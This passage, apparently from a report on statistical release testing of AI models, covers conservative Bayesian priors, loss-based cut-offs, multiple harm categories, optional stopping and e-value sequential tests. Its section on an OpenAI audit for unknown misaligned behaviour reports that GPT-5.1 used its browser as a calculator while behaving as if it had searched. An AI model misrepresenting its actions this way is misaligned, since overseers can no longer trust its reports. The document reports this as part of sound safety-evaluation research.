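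Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured the gap for the uniform prior. Their claims were about future use, such as a 99 percent probability of no failure in the next 46 demands on the software. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: up to 1 in a million, from there to a second cut-off, and above that cut-off. They tried second cut-offs of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000.

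| Claim | Clean trials, full uniform prior | Clean trials, conservative inference |
|---|---|---|
| 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands | 4,602 | about 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 90% probability of no failure in the next 500 | 4,602 | about 41,000 to 49,000 |
| 82% probability of no failure in the next 1,000 | 4,602 | about 43,000 to 52,000 |

The conservative analysis needs roughly nine to eleven times as many trials as the analysis with a uniform prior. The uniform prior puts nearly all its probability on high failure rates, which a run without failures quickly rules out. If the analyst assumes only that this probability lies somewhere above the cut-off, the worst case puts it on low rates that are much harder to rule out.

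An assessor who finds this too pessimistic can state more beliefs, if evidence supports them. Suppose a developer is 50 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. The opponent can now place only 10 percent at the threshold and must leave 40 percent just below it. The number of failure-free trials needed for 95 percent confidence falls from 3,270 to about 1,220. Salako and Muhammad point out that the conservative result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor adds finer statements of belief.

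### What can support the prior confidence

The result now depends on c, and testing cannot always improve on it. Suppose the assessor can state only a prior confidence c that the failure rate is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts probability c just below 1 in 1,000 and the rest exactly at it. Failure-free trials barely distinguish the two rates, so the lowest possible posterior probability that the model is safe stays at c however many trials the developer runs. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, the bound in the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who has stated a belief only about 1 in 10,000 can never claim a rate below 1 in 20,000, because the prior allows a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

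The prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues have in mind comes from a separate safety system whose only job is to stop a self-driving car. Engineers can keep that system simple, avoid machine learning in it and verify it by conventional methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence in a vehicle could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. Language model developers seldom have such a component. The filters that screen a model's outputs are often machine-learning models too, so they need the same kind of testing, and high confidence in them before testing would be harder to defend.

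The formula is simple enough that readers can solve it for the prior confidence needed to reach a given conclusion. With ε at 1 in 10,000, 3,000 trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit if the prior confidence was at least 56 percent. A regulator doesn't need to accept the developer's own figure, only to decide whether the evidence available before testing justified at least 56 percent confidence in a failure rate a tenth of the limit. This is a much narrower dispute than one over the shape of the whole prior distribution.

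### When a trial fails

In conservative inference, a single failure can reduce the lowest posterior probability of safety to zero, no matter how many successes follow. This happens when the assessor has stated only a confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. After a failure, the opponent can place that probability on failure rates close to zero instead of at ε. A model with such a low rate would almost never fail, so the observed failure becomes strong evidence against safety.

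To prevent this, the assessor has to add a lower limit on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues justify one for cars by noting that a tyre or engine can always fail. Suppose a developer can argue that no model of this kind fails less than once in a million times, and is 90 percent confident that this one fails at most once in 10,000. The developer needed 830 trials with no failures, but needs about 7,660 if there is one failure, well above the 4,742 that an exact test requires when it allows one failure. In the cars example, with one fatality and a target somewhat below the human rate, the uniform prior requires about 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative analysis requires 3.9 billion despite 90 percent prior confidence.

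Part of this penalty is sensible, because a failure is strong evidence against a prior concentrated on extremely low failure rates. But much of it arises because the opponent can assume that a safe model would have been almost perfect, which few developers believe. A developer who expects an occasional failure should assign probabilities to several ranges of failure rates in advance.

### Conservative for which claim?

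The least favourable prior also depends on what the developer wants to claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that the most cautious prior for one claim may be far from cautious for another.

In the running example, a developer who is 50 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 completes 3,000 clean trials and wants to forecast the next 1,000 uses. Under the two-rate prior above, with half the probability at 1 in 10,000 and half at the threshold of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failure in those uses is 87 percent. An opponent can lower this to about 83.5 percent with a prior that is still consistent with the developer's belief, by moving the second half of the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,100. A model with that rate is more likely to pass all 3,000 trials, so more of the probability stays on that rate afterward, and the rate is still high enough to cause failures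 fairly often in the next 1,000 uses.

But the second prior allows only two failure rates, both below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so under it the model is certain to be safe. That makes it one of the least cautious priors for the release claim. A developer who reports both the probability that the model is safe and the chance of a period without failures therefore has to find a separate worst-case prior for each.

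## Which error rates and evidence cut-offs should a release rule use?

Most examples so far have required a 95 percent posterior probability of safety or used an α of 5 percent, both of which are conventional figures. A developer or regulator can instead set the cut-off according to how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### From costs to a cut-off

A false release exposes users to harm, and a false rejection delays a useful model. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of a false release divided by the cost of a needless delay. If a needless delay costs one unit and correct decisions cost nothing, the expected losses after the trials are

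releasing: L × P(unsafe | data)

holding back: 1 × P(safe | data)

Releasing is at least as good as holding back when

P(unsafe | data) / P(safe | data) ≤ 1/L

The developer should therefore release the model if its probability of being safe is at least L/(L + 1). The cut-off is 95 percent if a false release is 19 times as bad as a delay, and 99.01 percent if it is 100 times as bad. With a uniform prior, 3,000 trials without a failure give odds of safety of 19.1 to 1, just above the 19 to 1 needed for the first cut-off and far below the 100 to 1 needed for the second.

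Kaur converts this rule into a required amount of evidence. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor, the developer needs

Bayes factor ≥ L × prior odds of unsafe to safe

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the trials must favour safety by a factor of 100. An assessor who starts with a 10 percent probability of safety needs a factor of 900, and one who starts with 90 percent needs about 11. The table gives the number of clean trials required if an unsafe model fails 1 time in 1,000 and a safe one fails 1 time in 10,000.

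| Loss ratio L | 10% probability of safety before testing | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,998 | 2,558 | 118 |
| 100 | 7,555 | 5,115 | 2,675 |
| 1,000 | 10,112 | 7,672 | 5,232 |

Kaur assumes that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, which makes the two harder to tell apart, and gets 9,204 trials for the middle cell.

Nobody can measure L precisely, but the number of trials depends only on its logarithm. If two people's estimates of L differ by a factor of ten, the numbers of trials they require differ by roughly 2,560. Their estimates may well differ by that much, because a delay mostly harms the developer, while a false release may mostly harm other people.

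The rule also assumes that every false release is equally bad, whether the model fails 1 time in 999 or 1 time in 10, which suits a legal limit. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of failures, and the threshold is the failure rate at which harm equals benefit, the developer should release the model whenever its posterior mean failure rate is at or below the threshold. With a uniform prior, this takes only 998 trials without a failure, far fewer than under the original rule, because a model slightly over the threshold does only slightly more harm than good.

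### What an α of 5 percent assumes

The same reasoning shows which α a given loss ratio L supports. In the plan of 4,742 trials, with the two failure rates from the table above, no failures would favour the safe rate by a factor of 71.5 and one failure by 7.1. Two failures would give a factor of 0.71, which favours the unsafe rate. With even prior odds, the developer should release only if the factor for the observed result is at least L.

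| Loss ratio L | Failures to allow in 4,742 trials | Resulting α | Model at 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 to 7.1 | 1 | 5.0% | 92% |
| 7.1 to 71.5 | 0 | 0.9% | 62% |
| Above 71.5 | Do not release on this test | 0% | 0% |

An α of 5 percent therefore minimises the expected loss only if the loss from a false release is between about 0.7 and 7 times the loss from a needless delay. Few people would accept a ratio that low for a serious harm. If the model had a 90 percent probability of being safe before testing, the range would be about 6 to 64, so justifying an α requires some view of the prior odds.

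The best α also falls as the test grows. With L at 10 and even odds, the best rule for 4,742 trials allows no failures, which gives an α of 0.9 percent. For 19,439 trials, it allows six, which gives an α of about 0.04 percent and still passes 99.6 percent of models that fail 1 time in 10,000. The usual plan of that size keeps α at 5 percent and allows 12 failures, so the extra trials reduce only false rejections, not false releases.

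A frequentist can reply that these calculations need prior odds, and that perhaps nobody else shares the developer's prior. An α of 5 percent caps the chance of releasing any unsafe model at 5 percent, whatever anyone believed beforehand. *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors in two-arm clinical Phase II Trials* (Kelter, 2026) describes the same conflict of interest in medicine, where regulators will almost always insist on an uninformative prior for the analysis, while investigators may be tempted to use an informative one because it lets them recruit fewer patients.

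This is a good argument for a fixed α that the developer cannot negotiate, but it doesn't determine what α should be. A regulator who sets α still has to judge the prior odds and how bad each kind of error would be, but makes that judgement once for all developers.

The earlier limit on the Bayes factor gives that regulator a starting point. If the unsafe rate is fixed at the threshold, the Bayes factor can never exceed 1/p, so a result can justify release only if

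p ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of unsafe to safe)

With L at 100 and even odds, the p-value must be at most 1 percent, which takes at least 4,603 trials without a failure. A p-value that low isn't enough to justify release, because the Bayes factor is usually below its upper limit. But a regulator who accepts those odds and that value of L can rule out an α of 5 percent without knowing how often safe models fail.

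### How many released models are unsafe

A regulator who approves many models may care more about the share of approved models that are unsafe. Let π be the share of candidates that are unsafe. If every unsafe model sits at the threshold, the share of unsafe models among those that pass is

π × α / [π × α + (1 − π) × power]

The table applies this to the rule of 2,995 clean trials, again assuming that safe models fail 1 time in 10,000. It also shows how many clean trials would be needed to bring the unsafe share down to 5 percent.

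| Unsafe share of candidates | Unsafe share of models that pass 2,995 clean trials | Clean trials for an unsafe share of 5% | α of that longer or shorter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 830 | 44% |
| 50% | 6% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 38% | 5,710 | 0.33% |
| 99% | 87% | 8,373 | 0.023% |

The α that keeps unsafe models at 5 percent of approvals ranges from about 0.025 percent to 44 percent. If a regulator uses the same α for every developer, unsafe models will therefore make up a much larger share of approvals for developers with bad records than for those with good records.

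The results also depend on how far the models' failure rates are from the limit. If half the candidates are unsafe and the safe ones fail 1 time in 2,000, only 22 percent of the safe ones pass, and the unsafe share of the models that pass rises from 6 to 18 percent. If the safe ones instead fail 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe ones fail 1 time in 500, the unsafe share falls to about 0.3 percent.

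A regulator would have to estimate π from records of past candidates, including those that developers withdrew. An informative prior needs the same kind of records, and the formula is Bayes' theorem applied to a population of models. A regulator without such records can still enforce α but can't say what share of the approved models are unsafe.

### The long-run errors of Bayesian rules

An analyst can check a Bayesian release rule the same way as an exact test, by fixing a failure rate and calculating how often a model with that rate would pass. The table gives the results for rules that release a model once a run without failures gives a 95 percent probability that the model's failure rate is below the threshold.

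| Prior | Clean trials required | Model at 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Jeffreys | about 1,920 | 15% |
| Conservative inference, 90% confident in 1 in 10,000 | 830 | 44% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | about 580 | 56% |
| Even odds, spread evenly within each side | 18 | 98% |

A Bayesian who believes the Jeffreys prior need not worry about the 15 percent, because most unsafe models under that prior fail far too often to pass 1,920 trials. Averaged over that prior, an unsafe model passes about 0.07 percent of the time. But if a developer adjusts a model until it nearly meets the limit, its failure rate may be very close to the threshold, and the 15 percent is then more relevant.

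The error rate also depends on the number of trials. With 3,000 trials, the Jeffreys rule allows no failures, and a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold passes 5.0 percent of the time. At about 3,900 trials, the rule starts to allow one failure, and the model's chance of passing jumps to about 10 percent. Anyone who reports the long-run error of a Bayesian rule therefore has to give the planned number of trials.

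An analyst can calibrate the rule by raising the cut-off until the false release rate is acceptable. With the Jeffreys prior, a cut-off of about 98.6 percent keeps that rate within 5 percent. But calibration also removes most of the prior's effect. With any prior, more failures never raise the probability of safety, so a cut-off on that probability amounts to "release if there are at most c failures", which is also the form of the exact test. No such rule can keep false releases within 5 percent with fewer than 2,995 trials. Once the rule is calibrated at the threshold, a favourable prior can no longer shorten the test, although an unfavourable one can still lengthen it.

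### Planning a study around a Bayes factor

Kelter and Pawel (2025), in *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors in the Binomial Setting*, propose a compromise between the two approaches. The researcher reports a Bayes factor but chooses the number of trials so that the test has acceptable long-run errors. The method uses two priors. The analysis prior goes into the Bayes factor itself, and the design prior describes the rates that the researcher expects when planning the study. For each possible number of trials, the method then has three steps:

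1. Find the counts for which the Bayes factor under the analysis prior reaches the chosen cut-off, such as 10.
2. Calculate how probable those counts are if the claim is false, averaged over the design prior. This is the Bayesian type I error rate.
3. Calculate how probable they are if the claim is true, averaged in the same way. This is the Bayesian power.

The researcher chooses the smallest number of trials that meets both targets. Kelter and Pawel solve for it numerically, without the simulations that most Bayesian planning requires.

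Kelter and Pawel's main example is a trial of a lung cancer treatment. The existing treatment works for about 20 percent of patients, and the researchers want a Bayes factor of at least 10 for the claim that the new one does better. With flat priors, a 10 percent limit on false positives and a target of 90 percent power, the method gives a sample size of 110 patients. The Bayesian power is then 90.05 percent and the Bayesian type I error rate is 0.16 percent. If the new treatment works for exactly 20 percent of patients, the false positive rate is 2.47 percent, about 15 times as high. Both rates are below the 10 percent limit.

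In a release test, the claim is that the rate is low rather than high, so the hypotheses swap roles, and flat priors can then produce a very weak test. Suppose the developer wants a Bayes factor of at least 20, a Bayesian type I error rate of at most 5 percent and a power of at least 90 percent, and spreads the prior evenly within each hypothesis. The run of 19 clean trials discussed earlier meets all three targets, with a Bayesian type I error rate of 4.9 percent and a power of 99 percent, even though a model at the threshold would almost always pass.

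The developer can fix this within the same method. Kelter and Pawel note that concentrating the design prior on the boundary gives the ordinary frequentist calculation. If the developer sets the unsafe rate at 1 in 1,000 and the safe rate at 1 in 10,000 in both priors and keeps the other targets, the plan requires 8,443 trials and allows up to two failures. A model at the threshold then passes about 1 percent of the time, and a model at 1 in 10,000 passes 95 percent.

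The exact test needs only 4,742 trials for 92 percent power. A Bayes factor cut-off needs 3,701 more because it requires every result that leads to release to be strong evidence. Under the exact test, a model that passes with one failure is treated the same as a model with no failures, even though the Bayes factor in its favour is only 7.1.

Adding trials can lower power. In this example, power falls from 72 percent at 3,327 trials to 56 percent at 5,884, because the rule still allows no failures. At 5,885 trials the rule allows one failure, and power jumps to 88 percent. Kelter and Pawel's software guards against such drops by checking that the target still holds for at least ten further observations. That gives little protection when each drop spans thousands of trials, so a developer who adds trials to the plan should recalculate the power first.

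### What the FDA accepts

Drug regulators have had to decide how far to rely on a sponsor's prior. According to Kelter and Pawel, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted Bayesian analyses in 2010 if they had suitable frequentist error rates. The agency takes a broader position in a non-binding draft guidance from January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The comment period ran until 13 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials* (2026).

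A typical Bayesian criterion in the draft requires the posterior probability that the treatment effect exceeds some value a to be greater than some cut-off c. The FDA describes three ways to choose these numbers:

- Calibrate them so that the type I error rate stays within a limit, typically 2.5 percent in a one-sided test. The agency considers this suitable when the prior contains little information or when the Bayesian method mainly helps to run a complex adaptive trial.
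- Interpret the posterior directly. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the agency and the sponsor can ask whether the remaining probability that the drug doesn't work is small enough.
- Choose the criterion from the benefits and risks, for example by minimising the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one.

The second option lets a sponsor benefit from earlier data, which strict calibration would prevent. In return, the FDA wants strong justification for any prior that borrows outside information, and the sponsor must specify that prior in advance. The third option is a more general form of the loss-ratio rule.

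If the FDA and the sponsor agree not to calibrate to the type I error rate, the sponsor reports other long-run properties. One is the probability of a correct decision, such as the share of positive simulated trials in which the drug really worked. For a release test, this is the share of released models that are safe. The agency also recommends calculating these properties under several design priors, including pessimistic ones, to see how often the rule would be wrong if the analysis prior were mistaken. Ji (2026) concludes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that sponsors must justify their success criteria and priors and evaluate these properties in advance.

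An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, but the calibrated route would be easier to apply at first. A drug sponsor who borrows data from adults for a trial in children can cite similarities in the disease and in the response to the drug. A developer would need an equally good reason to think that the old model's failures predict the new one's. At the 2.5 percent level usual for drugs, the running example would require 3,688 trials with no failures.

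### Many kinds of harm

Developers usually test for more than one kind of harm. Suppose a developer tests ten harm categories, each with its own threshold and exact test at an α of 5 percent, and releases the model only if it passes all ten. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, although statisticians usually apply one when they run several.

Suppose the model is unsafe in at least one category, say cyberattacks. The developer can release it only if it passes every test, including the one for cyberattacks, and it passes that test at most 5 percent of the time. The chance of a false release is therefore at most 5 percent, however many categories there are and however their results are related.

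The extra tests make false rejections more common. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 in every category has a 74 percent chance of passing one test that requires 2,995 trials with no failures, but a 5 percent chance of passing all ten such tests if they are independent. Running about 7,750 trials per category and allowing up to three failures in each category raises the chance of passing all ten to 92 percent.

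A developer does need a correction if it makes a separate claim about each category that passes, for example to enable only those features. If all ten rates are exactly at their thresholds and the tests are independent, the developer has a 40 percent chance of falsely passing at least one category. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. Each category's test then uses an α of 0.5 percent and requires 5,296 clean trials. Drug companies often make such separate claims about several outcomes of a trial, so the FDA's usual limit of 2.5 percent applies to the whole set of main and secondary outcomes.

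The two approaches give nearly the same answer for one category but different answers for ten. With independent uniform priors, about 3,000 trials without a failure in each category give a 95 percent probability that the model is safe in any one category, but only a 60 percent probability that it is safe in all ten. To raise that joint probability to 95 percent, the developer needs 5,272 failure-free trials per category.

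Both calculations are correct. The exact test limits the chance of releasing any model that is unsafe in at least one category, and such a model is hardest to catch when only one category is unsafe. The posterior accounts for every way the model could be unsafe, and there are more ways with ten categories than with one. If failure rates in different categories tend to be high or low together, the independent priors understate the probability that all ten are safe.

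Whichever method they use, developers have to fix the categories before testing. Otherwise they could drop a category that failed or merge it with a safer one. Kaur recommends registering the categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance and reporting results separately for each category.

### OpenAI's test for unknown misbehaviour

Some kinds of failure have no category yet because nobody has seen them. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) preregistered a test for such failures in GPT-5.4 Thinking. They tested the claim that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at or above a stated rate. The test used about 700,000 conversations from 7 to 21 days after release, so it couldn't have prevented the release.

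An automated audit searched the conversations for behaviour outside the 20 known categories, and a separate review decided whether each finding was a new type. Williams and colleagues assumed that this procedure would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new types.

They divided the α of 5 percent by 10, which allows each type a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They then solved for the lowest rate θ* that satisfies

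P(fewer than 10 occurrences | n = 700,000, θ*) ≤ 0.5%

The test uses a threshold rate of 0.00286 percent, or about 1 in 35,000, at which a type would appear 20 times on average. If the procedure finds no new type with at least 10 occurrences, the test concludes that no type is that common. The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new types, which Williams and colleagues describe as consistent with their hypothesis.

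Dividing α by 10 relies on a union bound, which adds the probabilities of several errors to get an upper limit on the chance that any occurs. The claim being tested doesn't need this correction, for the same reason that a developer who tests ten harm categories doesn't need one. Suppose some new type is more common than the stated rate. The test wrongly concludes that no such type exists only if every new type, including that one, appears fewer than 10 times. This is no more likely than that one type appearing fewer than 10 times.

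An α of 5 percent for a single type would therefore have been enough, and the detectable rate would have been about 0.00224 percent, or 1 in 44,600. There would also have been no need to assume at most 10 new types, provided that the rules for separating types didn't depend on the results. The union bound is necessary for the stronger claim that the audit would find *every* new type above the detectable rate, which matters if the audit finds one new type and the developer wants to know whether it missed others.

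The assumption of perfect recall matters more. If the audit had only a 90 percent chance of finding a type with at least 10 occurrences, the chance of missing a type at the stated rate would be about 10 percent, twice the intended α. The unnecessary division by 10 leaves some room for error, since the chance of a wrong conclusion stays within 5 percent if recall is at least 95.5 percent.

There is little evidence that recall is that high. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught, before release, one earlier problem in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. OpenAI could measure recall more directly by planting known types of misbehaviour in the data, with at least 10 examples of each. By the same arithmetic as for a clean run, the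 audit would have to find all of 65 independently chosen types to show, at the 5 percent level, that its recall is above 95.5 percent.

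## What if the developer checks results early or retests after a fix?

The exact test's 5 percent error rate assumes that the developer fixes the number of trials in advance and runs the test once. If a model's failure rate is exactly at the threshold, and the developer gives it three independent attempts at 2,995 clean trials and releases it after any success, the chance of a false release is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. With no limit on attempts, the model is certain to pass eventually, after about 19,000 trials on average if each attempt ends at its first failure. A model that fails 1 time in 500 is also certain to pass eventually, after about 200,000 trials on average.

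### How a model gets extra chances

Few developers would rerun a failed test unchanged until it passed, but ordinary testing can have a similar effect.

Stopping early because the results look good can raise the false release rate. Suppose the plan allows two failures in 6,294 trials, but the developer also releases the model if the first 2,995 trials are clean. Each rule alone has a false release rate of 5 percent, but using both raises it to 8.2 percent, because some models at the threshold start with a clean run and would have failed more than twice by the end. A plan that allows no failures doesn't have this problem, because the p-value of a clean run only falls to 5 percent at trial 2,995, so checking sooner can't lead to a release.

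A developer may also extend a test that the model has failed. After one failure in 2,995 trials, the developer could continue to 4,742, where the exact test allows one failure. This raises the false release rate to 7.6 percent, and extending the test again to 6,294 trials, where it allows two failures, raises the rate to 9.4 percent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking the p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. In a release test, a model exactly at the threshold will therefore always pass if the developer keeps testing long enough.

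Retesting a model after a fix is different, because the new version may have a different failure rate. If the fix did nothing, three attempts give the same 14 percent as before. If it lowered or raised the failure rate, the old results don't measure the new version's rate.

### Why the stopping rule does not change the posterior

Suppose two laboratories each test the same model 4,742 times and see one failure, on trial 2,000. Laboratory A planned 4,742 trials from the start. Laboratory B planned to release the model if the first 2,995 trials had no failures, and extended the test when it saw the failure.

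Under A's plan, the probability of exactly one failure is 4,742 × θ × (1 − θ)⁴⁷⁴¹. B would have stopped after 2,995 trials without a failure, so under B's plan the one failure had to occur in those trials, and the probability is 2,995 × θ × (1 − θ)⁴⁷⁴¹. Only the number in front differs, and it cancels when Bayes' theorem rescales the posterior to an area of 1 because it doesn't depend on θ. With a uniform prior, both laboratories get a 95 percent probability that the model is safe.

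This is an application of the likelihood principle, that data should affect a conclusion about θ only through their probability at each value of θ. The best argument for it is that the laboratories saw the same outputs from the same model, and the model's failure rate cannot depend on what B intended to do next. An exact test still passes the model in laboratory A but not in laboratory B, whose procedure has an error rate of 7.6 percent.

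An auditor may also be unable to learn what the tester intended. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) describes researchers who collect a second sample because the first gave a promising p-value of 0.02. They may not know whether they would have continued after a p-value of 0.04, but a conventional correction depends on the answer. *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (Bon and Robert, 2024) points out that statisticians have long used the freedom to continue sampling as an argument for the Bayesian approach.

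The principle applies only if the decision to stop depends on the recorded trials and the developer reports all of them. If a developer runs three tests and publishes only the one with no failures, even a Bayesian analysis of that test will be wrong, because the developer has hidden the other results.

### The determined tester

A developer can exploit this freedom. Suppose they use a uniform prior and release the model as soon as its probability of being safe reaches 95 percent. The posterior probability that the model is unsafe is almost identical to the p-value, so this rule is nearly the same as checking the p-value after every trial and stopping once it falls to 5 percent. A model at the threshold passes 9.4 percent of the time by the third opportunity and is certain to pass eventually if testing continues. Critics of the likelihood principle find this unacceptable, because the developer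 knows before the first trial that such a model will pass.

Bayesians reply that the posterior remains calibrated on average over the prior, whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop testing. If the developer releases a model only when its posterior probability of being unsafe is at most 5 percent, and the tested models' failure rates follow the prior, then on average at most 5 percent of released models are unsafe.

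Both claims are true, but they concern different groups of models. Under the uniform prior, only about 1 unsafe model in 1,000 has a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, the range where repeated checks most increase the chance of passing. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 500 has only about a 0.3 percent chance of ever passing. As with the Jeffreys prior, a low average error offers little reassurance if developers adjust their models until they nearly meet the limit. A regulator who can't rule that out needs a rule that allows repeated checks and still limits the chance of passing a model at every unsafe failure rate.

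### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, was designed for repeated checks. The developer picks one safe rate and one unsafe rate, updates the likelihood ratio after every trial, and stops when it reaches either of two boundaries. If β is the allowed probability of a false rejection, the boundaries are

release at (1 − β)/α

reject at β/(1 − α)

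For example, a test might use a safe rate of 1 in 10,000, an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, an α of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. The developer releases the model when the likelihood ratio of the safe rate to the unsafe rate reaches 0.8/0.05 = 16 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21.

Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. The ratio starts at 1 and, with no failures, reaches 16 after 3,079 trials. Recovering from a failure takes about 2,557 more clean trials. If the first failure occurs within the first 827 trials, the ratio falls below the lower boundary and the test ends.

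Wald's boundaries are approximate because a failure usually takes the likelihood ratio well past the lower boundary. An exact calculation gives a power of 89 percent instead of 80, but also a false release rate of 5.6 percent instead of 5. The test takes about 3,350 trials on average for the safe model and about 1,400 for the unsafe one. The fixed plan of 4,742 trials has similar error rates, so the sequential test saves nearly 30 percent of the trials for the safe model and more for the unsafe one.

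*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the same test to compare two language models. It calculates how many tokens, or fragments of text, an observer would have to read before declaring that one predicts the text better.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

Raising the release boundary from 16 to 20 lowers the error rate to 5 percent. This guarantee holds for every unsafe failure rate, however long the test runs. The proof uses e-values.

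An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data. Its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. The gambler starts with $1, and large winnings are evidence that the model is safe.

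The likelihood ratio with the unsafe rate fixed at the threshold works in this way. Let θ₁ be the safe rate that the gambler bets on, and suppose the model's true failure rate is θ. On average, one trial multiplies the gambler's money by

(1 − θ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀) + θ × θ₁/θ₀

If θ equals θ₀, the denominators cancel and the average is (1 − θ₁) + θ₁ = 1. If θ is higher, the first multiplier, which is above 1, gets less weight and the second, which is below 1, gets more, so the average falls below 1. The gambler therefore can't make a profit on average if the model is unsafe.

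Since this holds for each trial whatever happened before, the gambler's average holding stays at or below $1 even if they decide when to stop as the results come in. Suppose they stop as soon as they have $20. If they reach that amount with probability P, their average holding is at least $20 × P. That average can't exceed $1, so P is at most 1/20, or 5 percent.

This result is Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes as a sequential extension of Markov's inequality. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single check at a fixed time. Even if the developer checks the ratio after every trial, extends a disappointing test or stops at any point, the ratio for an unsafe model has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

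The gambler still has to choose θ₁, and this choice affects power but not the error guarantee.

| Bet on the safe rate | Clean trials to reach 20 | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 2,995 | The gambler has lost everything |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 2,557 more clean trials |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 in 1,000 | about 4,510 | The gambler loses less, and can recover |

The bet on zero is the exact test for a clean run. It needs the fewest trials, but one failure ends it. With the bet on 1 in 10,000, a model that really has that rate is certain to pass eventually and takes about 4,470 trials on average. But a model that fails 1 time in 2,000 has only about a 51 percent chance of ever passing, because its occasional failures lower the e-value more than its clean trials raise it. Spreading the bet over all safe rates solves this problem but requires a longer clean run. The spread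 bet is still an e-value because an average of e-values is an e-value.

### Why most Bayes factors lack this guarantee

The spread bet is also a Bayes factor, with a uniform prior over safe failure rates and all the unsafe probability at the threshold. A Bayesian who uses this prior, starts from even odds, and releases the model when the Bayes factor reaches 20 therefore also gets the frequentist guarantee.

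The guarantee disappears if the unsafe part of the prior is spread over a range of failure rates. With a uniform prior on each side of the threshold, the first clean trial gives a Bayes factor of about 2. A model exactly at the threshold produces a clean trial 99.9 percent of the time, so a gambler whose stake is multiplied by the Bayes factor would almost double their money on average against an unsafe model. This is why the factor could pass 20 after only 19 clean trials.

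Grünwald and colleagues explain the general reason. A Bayes factor averages 1 when the failure rate is drawn from the null hypothesis's prior, but an e-value must average at most 1 at every rate the null hypothesis allows. The two conditions match when the null hypothesis allows only one rate. Otherwise, most Bayes factors average more than 1 at some of the allowed rates.

They also prove that for any prior on the alternative hypothesis, here the claim of safety, there is a matching prior on the null hypothesis that restores the guarantee. (In some problems that prior exists only as a limit.) In the release test, the matching prior puts all the unsafe probability at the threshold. They admit that choosing one prior to fit the other may feel "un-Bayesian". A developer who believes that most unsafe models fail far more often than the threshold would report a Bayes factor they don't believe.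 This seems acceptable for a release decision, since the reported factor will understate the evidence from a clean run.

Bon and Robert also object that when testers multiply e-values from successive batches, generally only the first is a coherent Bayes factor, so the product has no Bayesian meaning. A developer can avoid this in the release test by fixing the unsafe rate at the threshold and using each batch's posterior for safe rates as the prior for the next batch. The product is then the Bayes factor for all the batches together. If another team takes over and chooses its own prior, the product may no longer be that Bayes factor, but the error limit still holds.

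### Sequential tests of language models

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses e-values to estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark without asking every question. For each possible accuracy, a hypothetical gambler bets that the true accuracy is different. The evaluator rules out an accuracy once its gambler's money has reached 1/α times the starting amount. The remaining accuracies form a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true accuracy throughout the test with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance.

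A developer could use a confidence sequence for failure rates and release the model once its upper bound fell below the threshold. Hsu and Shekhar also use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask next. If those results predict the new model's answers poorly, the range narrows more slowly but remains valid. In some of their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random did better than the adaptive methods, so a developer may not need them. They estimate average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which doesn't directly measure performance on new prompts.

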